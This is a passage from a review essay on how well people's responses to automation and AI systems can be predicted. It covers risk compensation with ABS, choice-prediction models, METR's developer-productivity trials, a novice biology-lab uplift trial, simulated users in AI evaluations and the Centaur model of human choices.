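The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) that a model fitted before a policy change can fail after it, because relationships in past data may depend on the policy in force at the time. For example, the data might show that firms hire more people when prices rise unexpectedly. If a government then raises prices every year to create jobs, firms will come to expect the increases and stop responding. The model described the past correctly but fails under the new policy because firms' behaviour depends on what they expect the government to do.

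The same thing can happen with brakes. An analyst might use years of driving without ABS to work out how the distance to the car in front affects crashes, then calculate how many crashes shorter stopping distances would prevent. But drivers chose those distances partly because of how well their old brakes worked. Vrolix describes a study of Oslo taxis in which those with ABS followed 2.2 seconds behind the car in front and those without it 2.8 seconds. At 72 km/h, the difference is 12 metres, more than the 7 metres that ABS saved in the invented example above. More records from cars without ABS would make the model more precise but wouldn't correct the assumption that drivers with ABS keep the same distance.

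One remedy is to model the reasons for people's behaviour, which should change less than the behaviour. An analyst who knew how much risk drivers accept, and how they perceive it, could calculate how closely they would follow the car ahead with new brakes. Wilde's theory takes this approach, but it includes no way to measure acceptable risk, so it can't be used to calculate the distance. A more reliable remedy is to give people the real system, as in the Munich and IIHS studies, and measure what they do.

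Such a trial has to last long enough for people's initial reactions to fade. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, deaths and injuries fell sharply at once, probably because people drove very carefully, but accident rates returned to their earlier levels within a year. A three-month trial would have greatly overstated the benefit of the switch. The system also has to stay the same throughout the trial. The Volvo in the IIHS study received two software updates over three years, and the researchers couldn't tell whether these explained the differences between the groups.

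### Work that does not exist yet

A new system can create a job that nobody has ever done, so researchers can't observe it as they can observe driving with ABS. Woods and Dekker discussed this in *Anticipating the Effects of Technological Change* (2000) as the "envisioned world" problem, in which designers have to predict how people will work in a world that exists only as a plan. The plan is usually vague about details that will matter, people imagine it differently, and its supporters tend to be overconfident that it will work as they expect.

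A proposal for air traffic control shows the difficulty. Pilots would choose their own routes, and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. An analyst could study how quickly today's controllers notice that two aircraft are getting too close, but those controllers have usually assigned the routes and know what each aircraft is about to do. Under the proposal, they would lack that knowledge and would also have to decide when a situation was serious enough to overrule a pilot. An analyst couldn't use data on today's job to predict how well they would make that decision, because today's controllers don't have to make it.

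Dekker and Woods explained the rules of the future system to working controllers, pilots and airline dispatchers, and asked them to resolve a series of imaginary incidents together. If the controllers stepped in early, they had little evidence to justify restricting the pilots, but if they waited until the problem was obvious, they had little time left to solve it. Finding this dilemma before anyone had built the system could save a lot of money and possibly lives. But the exercise couldn't show how often controllers would step in too late, since that would depend on the final displays, the traffic, and the habits that controllers and pilots developed over years of using the system.

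A prototype, a realistic simulator and then a limited introduction would each reduce the uncertainty. General knowledge helps too. Young and Stanton (*To automate or not to automate*, 2023) observe that researchers have been describing the same human problems with automation for about forty years. An engineer can therefore expect people to pay too little attention to a new system that needs constant supervision, even before the job of supervising it exists.

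### The case for better models

The best evidence that models can improve comes from contests in which researchers predict choices before seeing them. *A Choice Prediction Competition* (Erev, Ert, Roth and colleagues, 2010) describes one. The organisers had people choose between simple gambles and published the results. They then invited other researchers to build models to predict the results of a second experiment, and fourteen teams entered. The second experiment used the same methods and new, randomly drawn gambles of the same kind.

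One way to score a model in these contests is to ask how many people an experimenter would have to test to make an equally good prediction. Suppose that 60 per cent of people choose a particular gamble and a model predicts 55 per cent. The error is 5 percentage points. An experimenter who tested a random group of *n* people would have a typical error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / *n*)

which equals 5 points when *n* is 96. The model is therefore worth about as much as an experiment with 96 people. That is impressive for a prediction made without testing anyone. As with evacuation times, though, a good prediction of the average can still be wrong about many individuals.

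The best model depended on how people learned about the gambles. When people read a description, a version of prospect theory predicted their choices best. It assumes that people give probabilities too much or too little weight. When people learned by trying the gambles, the best models assumed that they relied on a small sample of their experience.

That second finding can be applied to automation. If a system fails once in 100 uses, and an operator judges it by five remembered uses chosen at random, there is a 95 per cent chance (0.99⁵) that none of them includes a failure. Most of the time, then, the operator will treat the system as if it never fails. A model that successfully predicts people's choices between gambles can thus provide a precise possible reason why people skip checks, which researchers could test on people using an automated system.

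Larger experiments have improved predictions further. In *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) ran what was then the largest experiment on risky choices. They used machine learning to search for theories people could understand, and found one that predicted choices more accurately than existing theories. So at least some earlier errors came from the models and could be fixed with more data.

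A model can look poor because it misses a pattern or because there is little pattern to find. To separate these, researchers can estimate how accurate any model could be with the same information. If a naive rule has an error of 0.50, a theory has an error of 0.40 and the best achievable error is 0.35, the theory has captured

(0.50 − 0.40) / (0.50 − 0.35) = 67 per cent

of the predictable variation. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues call this share "completeness" in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (2022). By this measure, prospect theory captures nearly all the predictable variation in how people value simple gambles, so a new theory using the same information has little left to explain. In contrast, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017) found in *The Theory Is Predictive, but Is It Complete?* that existing theories captured only about 15 per cent of what was predictable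 when people tried to make up random sequences.

Researchers can use these estimates to judge whether a better model is worth looking for, but making them requires many observations of people in the same situation. Gambles are ideal for this because a choice takes seconds, the researcher knows all the relevant facts, and the gamble doesn't change as people learn to play it. Simple alarms and decision aids are fairly similar to gambles, and in the dot experiments one simple rule closely predicted people's performance with an aid. Success with gambles shows that average human choices can be highly predictable. But supervising a car for months is very different, so that success doesn't show that a model could have predicted how Tesla drivers would learn to silence a reminder.

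### Which limits are fundamental?

More data would help with all five causes, but often only after people have started to use the system:

| Cause | Data from before the system is in use | Data from its use |
|---|---|---|
| Rare failures | Can show only that a rate is probably below 3/*n* | Can measure the rate if enough people use the same version |
| Missing context | Help with conditions that someone thought to record | Reveal other conditions as they occur |
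| Differences between people | Can measure most of them | Can also reveal unusual users |
| Variation within one person | Can show how often, but not when | Have the same limit |
| Behavioural adaptation | Help only if people try the real system for long enough | Can measure it until the system changes |
| Work that doesn't exist yet | Can identify problems through staged incidents and prototypes | Can show how the work is really done |

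The evidence gives little support to the idea that human behaviour is unpredictable in principle. The closest thing to a fundamental limit is that the same person behaves inconsistently, and this mainly affects predictions of single actions. A safety engineer usually needs to know how often a large group will do something, and that rate can be quite stable even when each person is erratic.

Nobody can reliably estimate some quantities before a system is in use. The most important are how often very rare failures will occur and how people will behave after months or years with a new system. A better model can narrow the range of plausible answers, but its assumptions have to come from other systems, and only experience with the new one can show whether they hold. Existing data are nearly enough to overcome this limit for a small change to a familiar alarm, but for a new kind of work it is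 effectively impossible to overcome before the system is approved.

Young and Stanton would avoid the need for some of these predictions by changing the design. They argue that designers should hold automation back until it can do the whole task without human help, and meanwhile use the same sensors to give people better information. They accept that full automation of driving is probably decades away. Their alternative also requires a prediction about people, because drivers who can see better in the dark may drive faster, as they acknowledge.

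## How well have people's responses to AI systems been predicted?

The systems in the earlier sections mostly do one job in a fixed way. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, generate text or code in reply to almost any request. In two recent trials, researchers asked experts to predict how much these models would help people. In both trials, the experts predicted much more help than the researchers measured.

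### Which assumptions no longer hold?

A programmer might ask an AI model for code to calculate the refund when a customer cancels a subscription, and then have to decide what to do with the code. Models of how people respond to simple automation rely on several assumptions that are no longer safe for this task.

One assumption is that the aid has a stable reliability. Suppose half of an employee's requests to an AI are routine, and it gets 95 per cent of them right. The other half depend on quirks of her company's old software, and it gets only 45 per cent right, so its average reliability is 70 per cent. Count each right answer as a gain of 1 unit and each wrong answer as a loss of 3. Using the AI for everything then loses an average of 0.2 units per request (0.7 − 3 × 0.3). Using it only for routine requests gains an average of 0.8 units on each of them (0.95 − 3 × 0.05), or 0.4 per request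 overall. The AI's value to her therefore depends on whether she can tell the two kinds of request apart, which can't be predicted from its average reliability.

Older models also assume that errors come in a few known kinds. An alarm can ring when there is no fire or miss a real one, but the refund code can crash, pay the wrong amount in February, pay the same customer twice, or calculate correctly but let a stranger read the customer's bank details. Signal detection theory needs a yes-or-no question, and "is there anything wrong with this code?" is one that covers many different errors. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which programmers had trouble spotting errors in AI-written code because they understood it less well than code they had written themselves.

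The programmer can accept the code, edit it, take a few lines of it, reword her request, or give up and write it herself. Over ten exchanges, these five options allow nearly ten million possible sequences, compared with 1,024 if she could only accept or reject. Simkute and colleagues describe programmers who reviewed a suggestion, edited it and then deleted it. Researchers who recorded only the first click would count that suggestion as accepted. The programmer's wording also affects the quality of the answer, whereas an office clerk can't make a fire alarm more accurate.

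The product also changes. If testers can observe 50 programmers a month and the developer replaces the model every month, the upper bound on any one version's failure rate can't fall below about 6 per cent, even if they see no failures. They could pool results from several versions, but only by assuming that people respond to each version in the same way. Endsley (2023) argues in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* that users have a similar problem, because they learn what a system can do from experience and may not notice when an update makes that experience out of date. She recommends testing each changed system with users before its release.

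Finally, the older experiments usually gave people a way to check the aid. Skitka's students, for example, had gauges that were always right. The programmer can run tests, but they cover only the cases she thinks of, and she may have to read the contract to know the correct refund. Checking can take as long as doing the work herself. If she doesn't check, she may never find out that an answer was wrong, so using the AI more won't necessarily teach her when to trust it.

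### What carries over from simple automation

The job of supervising a machine has changed less. Endsley expects AI to cause the problems that Bainbridge described, including loss of skill and a poorer grasp of the situation, for as long as people have to correct its mistakes. Simkute and colleagues make a similar case for programming, where people who used to write code now evaluate it, much as process operators went from controlling a plant to watching it. In one early study they cite, programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot failed to finish their tasks more often than those using ordinary autocomplete, and those who finished were no faster. That tool is several generations old, so the result is better evidence of how reviewing can cancel a benefit than of how today's tools perform.

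People normally judge information by cues such as its source, its age and whether it conflicts with other information. Endsley adds that a chatbot's fluent answer, unlike an alarm, can hide these cues and sound equally confident whether it is right or wrong. She predicts that the more natural an AI's language becomes, the harder it will be for people to judge how trustworthy the AI is.

Like Bainbridge, Endsley predicts the direction of effects but not their size. Parts of her argument depend on the weaknesses of early 2023 systems, which she thought did little more than rephrase existing information. But her point about fluent language also applies to more accurate systems, because users of a model that is wrong once in 100 answers have even fewer chances to learn what a wrong answer looks like.

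### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, compared developers' forecasts with outcomes in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks from large software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether to allow AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long it took.

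The developers expected AI to reduce their task times by 24 per cent, but it increased them by 19 per cent. Outside experts' predictions were less accurate, although they had detailed information about the study and could earn money for accuracy. On average, 34 economists predicted a 39 per cent reduction and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38 per cent.

Unlike many of the failed predictions in earlier sections, this one got the direction wrong, and taking part in the trial hardly changed the developers' minds. Afterwards they estimated that AI had saved them 20 per cent of their time. They could predict reasonably well which tasks would take longer, as their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, with or without AI, but they misjudged how AI affected those times. One likely reason is that each developer did each task only once, either with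 or without AI, and so never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write requests, wait for answers and review them. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. This fits the break-even calculation for decision aids, in which an expert gains less than a novice from a right answer by the aid.

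Developers could choose whether to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed. If they had cared only about speed and known when AI would help, they could have ignored it the rest of the time and been no slower than without it. The slowdown therefore suggests over-reliance. But some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and knowingly choosing a slower method because it is easier isn't over-reliance. Becker and colleagues couldn't tell how much this mattered.

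The estimate is also uncertain because only 16 developers took part. The confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 per cent more time, so the true slowdown could have been very small. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time.

### The follow-up and the developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, using newer tools. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers now took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

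If the new estimate is right, a prediction of the returning developers' results based on the first trial would have got the direction wrong within a year. The new estimate may be wrong, since its interval includes no effect and overlaps slightly with the first trial's interval. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much.

The main problem was that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. More of them declined to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without it. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150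 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

An experiment can greatly underestimate the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take equally long without AI. AI saves 5 per cent of the time on six of them and 50 per cent on the other four, so the average saving is 23 per cent. If the developer holds back two of those four, the experiment will measure an average saving of about 16 per cent. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason.

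The refusals show that many developers had come to depend on AI, or at least to dislike working without it. They don't show that AI made those developers faster, because developers in the first trial also believed, mistakenly, that it did. Behavioural adaptation usually spoils predictions made before a system is in use, and here it also spoiled the measurement.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

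The second comparison between prediction and outcome matters for safety because AI models do well on written biology tests, and some experts fear that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. In a post on lessons from the trial, METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models would help beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use the internet either alone or with the leading AI models of mid-2025. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human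 cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict these figures before the results were known, including virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). The table compares their median forecasts with the results and with the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial.

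| Source of the figures | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Hong and colleagues' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, but even their forecast implied about 12 successes in the AI group, when there were four. The virologists overestimated the novices' success rates the most, perhaps because experts forget how hard the work is for a beginner. But they expected a fairly small relative benefit from AI, and the ratio between their two forecasts was the closest to the actual ratio.

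The trial is much stronger evidence against the predicted success rates than against the predicted benefit. There were only nine successes in total, so the confidence interval for the ratio is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it, and every ratio in the table is compatible with the data. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

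Other results suggest that AI helped a little. Among people with AI, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

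### Why test scores were a poor guide

A high score on a written test may not carry over to the laboratory. One reason may be that people don't know how to get good answers from the AI. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the model. But participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so a lack of use can't be the whole explanation.

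*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Laboratory work, however, requires skills that are easier to learn by watching someone, such as keeping cells free of contamination. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

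Hong and colleagues also found that the models frequently recommended incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI and likewise found frequent errors. Forecasters may therefore have misjudged the quality of the AI's advice rather than novices' ability to follow it. If so, a better model could remove the prediction error without any change in the people.

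Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. METR's developers still had a high opinion of AI at the end of their study. People in the laboratory may have been better able to correct their beliefs because dead cells and a failed DNA test are hard to miss, while a developer whose code works sees no sign that it took too long to write.

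Four new leading models came out during the trial, so the products it tested were already ageing when it ended. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to predict the results of a repeat trial. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters gave median predictions of 7 per cent success with AI in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. These may be too low, since Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models' advice had become more accurate by 2026. Repeating the trial would test whether the forecasters had overcorrected.

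### Do people and AI do better together?

Whether AI helps also depends on the baseline. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining the two tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about current language models. But the pattern matches the dot task, in which people would have done better by copying the aid.

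Later results with specialised AI can look much better because they compare people using AI with people working without it. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025), a survey of recent research, cites a 2025 study in which radiologists found 13.8 per cent more breast cancers with an AI system than without it. This doesn't show whether radiologists using AI did better than the AI would have done alone, so it doesn't contradict the meta-analysis. For a hospital that won't let AI read scans alone, the comparison with unaided radiologists is the useful one.

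### Measuring over-reliance on language models

Studies of language models often measure what happens to people's own abilities. Al-Refai and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 helped students solve mathematics problems, but the students then did worse without it than students who had never had it. This is similar to what Bainbridge predicted for process operators. Al-Refai and colleagues also cite a study that linked heavier use of AI to lower scores on critical thinking tests. This is weaker evidence, because people who dislike thinking through a problem may use AI more.

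Neither result shows how often people accept a wrong answer that they should have checked. Counting accepted errors doesn't show it either, as Biswas (2026) explains in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*. Suppose an AI is right 80 per cent of the time, partly right 10 per cent and wrong 10 per cent, and checking takes more effort than it's worth. The best policy is then to accept every answer unchecked. Someone who does so still scores 0.15 on a simple index of over-reliance that counts a partly right answer as half an error (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1).

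Biswas then simulates a population of users. Each can work alone, accept the AI's answer or check it, and learns more from checking than from accepting. When users also share their experiences, their opinions of the AI converge, but over-reliance stays at about 0.30 on a similar index. It rises to about 0.51 if people become more willing to accept answers unchecked when they see others do so. Making other people's checking visible reverses the effect in the simulation. Biswas presents the model as a way to explore mechanisms, not as a forecast, so an office should test this remedy on real people before using it.

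### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent carries out a series of actions, such as editing files and running commands, and may ask its user to approve each one. The user again has a simple choice between accepting and rejecting, so the older research on alarms and checking should apply more directly. If nearly every request is harmless, the attentional account of complacency predicts that people will read fewer of them over time, especially when they have something else to do. Some developers in METR's second experiment did have something else to do, because they worked on an unrelated task while they waited for an agent to finish or ran several agents at once.

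Researchers can't tell from an approval rate alone whether people read the requests. Suppose an agent asks permission for 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A user who approves everything without reading has an approval rate of 100 per cent, while one who reads every request and rejects only the harmful actions has a rate of 99 per cent. The rates are almost the same, but the first user allowed all 10 harmful actions and the second allowed none. Researchers would learn more by measuring how long each user took to answer, or by planting harmless test requests that a careful reader would reject.

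Approving a request unread isn't always complacent. If an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and each takes ten seconds to read, reading them all takes about 2 hours and 47 minutes, or about 17 minutes for each harmful request found. That is worthwhile only if each harmful request would do more damage than the loss of 17 minutes of the user's work. Deleting a customer database would do that much damage, but giving a file a bad name wouldn't. A designer could use the same calculation to decide which requests an agent should make, since every unnecessary one makes the user less likely to read the others.

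### Are responses to AI easier to measure?

Responses to AI can be much easier to measure than responses to alarms, even though the evidence so far might suggest they are harder to predict. Halden's experiment had 14 crews, and a year of European radar recordings contained about 1,500 collision-avoidance advisories. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites records that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. If each developer accepted ten AI suggestions a day, a mistake that happens once in 10,000 acceptances would occur about 22 times a day, a rate of data collection that an engineer studying first failures in a cockpit could never match.

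Usage records are most useful for studying common behaviour with the current version of a product. They can show how quickly people accept suggestions, how that changes over months and whether a new warning makes them slow down. A company can also give different versions of the warning to thousands of randomly chosen users. This would let it answer within weeks the kind of question that took years to study with ABS in taxis.

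The records are less useful when they don't contain the outcome that matters. In METR's first trial, developers using AI produced 47 per cent more lines of code relative to how long they had expected each task to take, but their actual working time rose by 19 per cent. A company that measured productivity by counting lines would have seen a large gain despite the slowdown. Similarly, in the Faros data, the gains for individual developers had persisted by May 2026, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. These comparisons were not randomised, so other changes in the same teams may explain part of the growth.

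Large sets of records can also lack a comparison group. If nearly everyone uses AI and those who don't are unusual, the records can't show how the users would have worked without it. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, or giving developers fixed tasks so that they can't hold back the ones they want AI for. Fixed tasks would prevent this selection but make the work less like what the developers normally do.

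Rare and serious failures remain difficult to predict, even with millions of users. A wrong answer that nobody checks leaves the same record as a right one, and by the time its consequences appear, the developer may have replaced the model. The biology trial avoided the first problem by testing every participant's results in the laboratory, but it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR's post on the trial proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker written tests still predict anything about people.

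## Can AI models stand in for people in these tests?

The biology trial was too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model, so many developers instead test AI systems on simulated users, which are AI models prompted or trained to act as human participants. A simulated user can hold thousands of conversations overnight, and nobody is hurt if the system being tested gives it dangerous advice. But it is still a model of human behavior, like the TCAS assumption that pilots respond in 5 seconds, so researchers have to check its predictions against what people do.

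There are two main ways to make an AI model stand in for a person. The simpler is to write a prompt that describes a person and a task, and have an ordinary language model respond as that person. This requires no data on how people behave in the task, because the model relies on what it learned from its training text. The other is fine-tuning, which means training a language model further on records of human choices so that it gives higher probabilities to the choices people made.

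### A simulated patient, step by step

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) compared simulated patients with real people. In one of its ten scenarios, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might be relevant.

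To create the patient, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the scenario and asked what healthcare it needed and which conditions made it think so. The prompt told the model to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language, keep its messages short and not invent symptoms. The simulated patient then started a conversation with a second model, which acted as the medical assistant, and the two exchanged messages until the patient answered both questions. The researchers scored the answers against the doctors' lists. They ran ten conversations per scenario with each of three assistants (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+), for a total of 300.

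The real people had the same scenarios, questions and assistants. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults either to use one of the three models or to a control group, who used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each person completed up to two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, with no patient in between.

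| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using the models were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people using the models named one, about 47 per cent of the control group did.

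Tests with simulated patients correctly predicted that adding a patient would lower accuracy in identifying the condition, but they reproduced at most 57 per cent of the drop. They predicted no drop in accuracy in choosing the course of action.

The simulated patients also varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, all ten simulated patients were right about what to do or all ten were wrong. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, all ten would be right only about 35 per cent of the time. A researcher therefore learns little more from running the same simulated patient ten times than from running it once.

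The simulation also did not identify which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated patients were 10 percentage points more accurate at choosing what to do in one scenario than in another, real people were only 2 to 3 points more accurate. Simulated patients' accuracy at naming conditions was unrelated to real people's accuracy. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per assistant, but they give a developer little reason to trust the simulation.

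### Where the information was lost

When real people talked to the assistants, information was lost in both directions. The assistants mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of these conversations, compared with 95 per cent when they were given the whole scenario. One reason is that people left things out. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later.

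A missing detail can greatly change the advice a person gets. The headache scenario described bleeding around the brain. Two people given this scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The other loss came after the assistant had given useful advice. In roughly half of the conversations that mentioned a relevant condition, the person's final answer didn't include one. The assistants suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, of which 34 per cent were relevant. People listed an average of 1.33, of which 39 per cent were relevant, so they did hardly better than if they had picked at random from the assistant's suggestions.

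The participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to role-play, and someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully or be too frightened to describe it well. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether people using them will do better. In this trial, the models' test scores did not reliably predict how well people did when using them. On exam questions about the same conditions, the models sometimes scored over 80 per cent where people using them scored under 20 per cent.

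### Simulated customers are easier to deal with

Two other comparisons used τ-bench, a popular test of AI agents that handle customer service. The agent might have to change an order or book a flight while following the company's rules, and a language model normally plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, using the same agent. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start, pushed back less when something went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably.

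*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these differences with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o was the agent throughout and also played the simulated customer.

| Measure | Simulated customers | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Customer messages with a question | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| Customer messages with polite phrases such as "please" | 39.2% | 19.9% |
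| Failures caused by the agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Failures caused by the customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |

For the last two rows, the researchers classified 45 failed conversations of each kind by hand. People more often said something ambiguous, misunderstood something or did only part of what the task required. A developer who relied on the simulation would therefore spend too much time correcting the agent's own mistakes and too little helping it deal with confused customers.

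The agent's average success rate was similar with simulated customers and real people, but its success rates at particular levels of difficulty differed more. Seshadri and colleagues selected 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, defined by how many times the agent had succeeded in five runs with simulated customers, from none to five. Its average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50 per cent, compared with 45 per cent with American participants. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 31 per cent of the Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs, it succeeded with only 39 per cent of them. Across all levels, the typical error was 15 percentage points.

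Some of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably due to how the researchers chose them. An agent that succeeds on a task 20 per cent of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵), so a new set of simulated runs would probably have scored above zero. The choice of tasks can't easily explain the shortfall on the moderate ones, because 60 per cent was already slightly below the simulated average for the whole benchmark.

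The simulation also represented some people less accurately than others. The agent succeeded with 51 per cent of participants who spoke Standard American English and 39 per cent of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulation's predictions were typically off by 12 points for the first group and 20 points for the second. The gap in success was widest among people over 55, although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English in that age group took part. Among participants under 35, the simulation predicted results for Indian participants as poorly as for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

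Better prompts can help somewhat. Telling the simulated customers to be less polite reduced the error for some of the groups they represented worst. But a developer can only find out which instructions help by comparing the results with those from real people.

### Centaur

Training a model on human choices could correct some of these differences. The most ambitious attempt is Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025) as a model that can predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be written in words. They collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10.7 million choices, and rewrote each experiment as text. A typical line records that the participant pressed C and lost 8 points. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open language model, to predict the choices.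 The parameters they added and trained amount to only 0.15 per cent of the number in the original model.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They scored each prediction by the negative log-likelihood,

−ln(*p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made. Lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and earlier models designed for particular tasks 0.56. Converting these back into probabilities, Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64 per cent (e^−0.44), compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the earlier models. The advantage is modest for any one choice, but Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

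The researchers then tested Centaur on changed versions of the tasks. Its training data included an experiment about spaceships looking for treasure, and it also predicted people's choices well when the story was about magic carpets instead. Another test used three slot machines, while the closest experiments in the training data had two. Centaur's prediction error on that test was 0.42, compared with 0.98 for the specialised model (lower is better).

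Centaur also beat Llama at predicting people's answers to logical reasoning problems, which the training data had left out, scoring 1.65 against 1.92 (lower is better). But a score of 1.65 is equivalent to giving the answers people chose a probability of only 19 per cent. The problems were based on a law school admission test whose questions normally have five options. If these problems also had five, giving each option 20 per cent would have been slightly more accurate than Centaur.

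### Does Centaur follow the task?

A model can predict people's choices well using little information about the task, because those choices often depend on previous ones. Suppose someone choosing between two buttons repeats their last choice on 80 per cent of trials. A model that used only this habit would score 0.50, better than the specialised models' average of 0.56 across all the tasks. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns like this. They found that Centaur could beat the specialised models even without a description of the task, but that it did worse than them in some other tasks without the history of choices.

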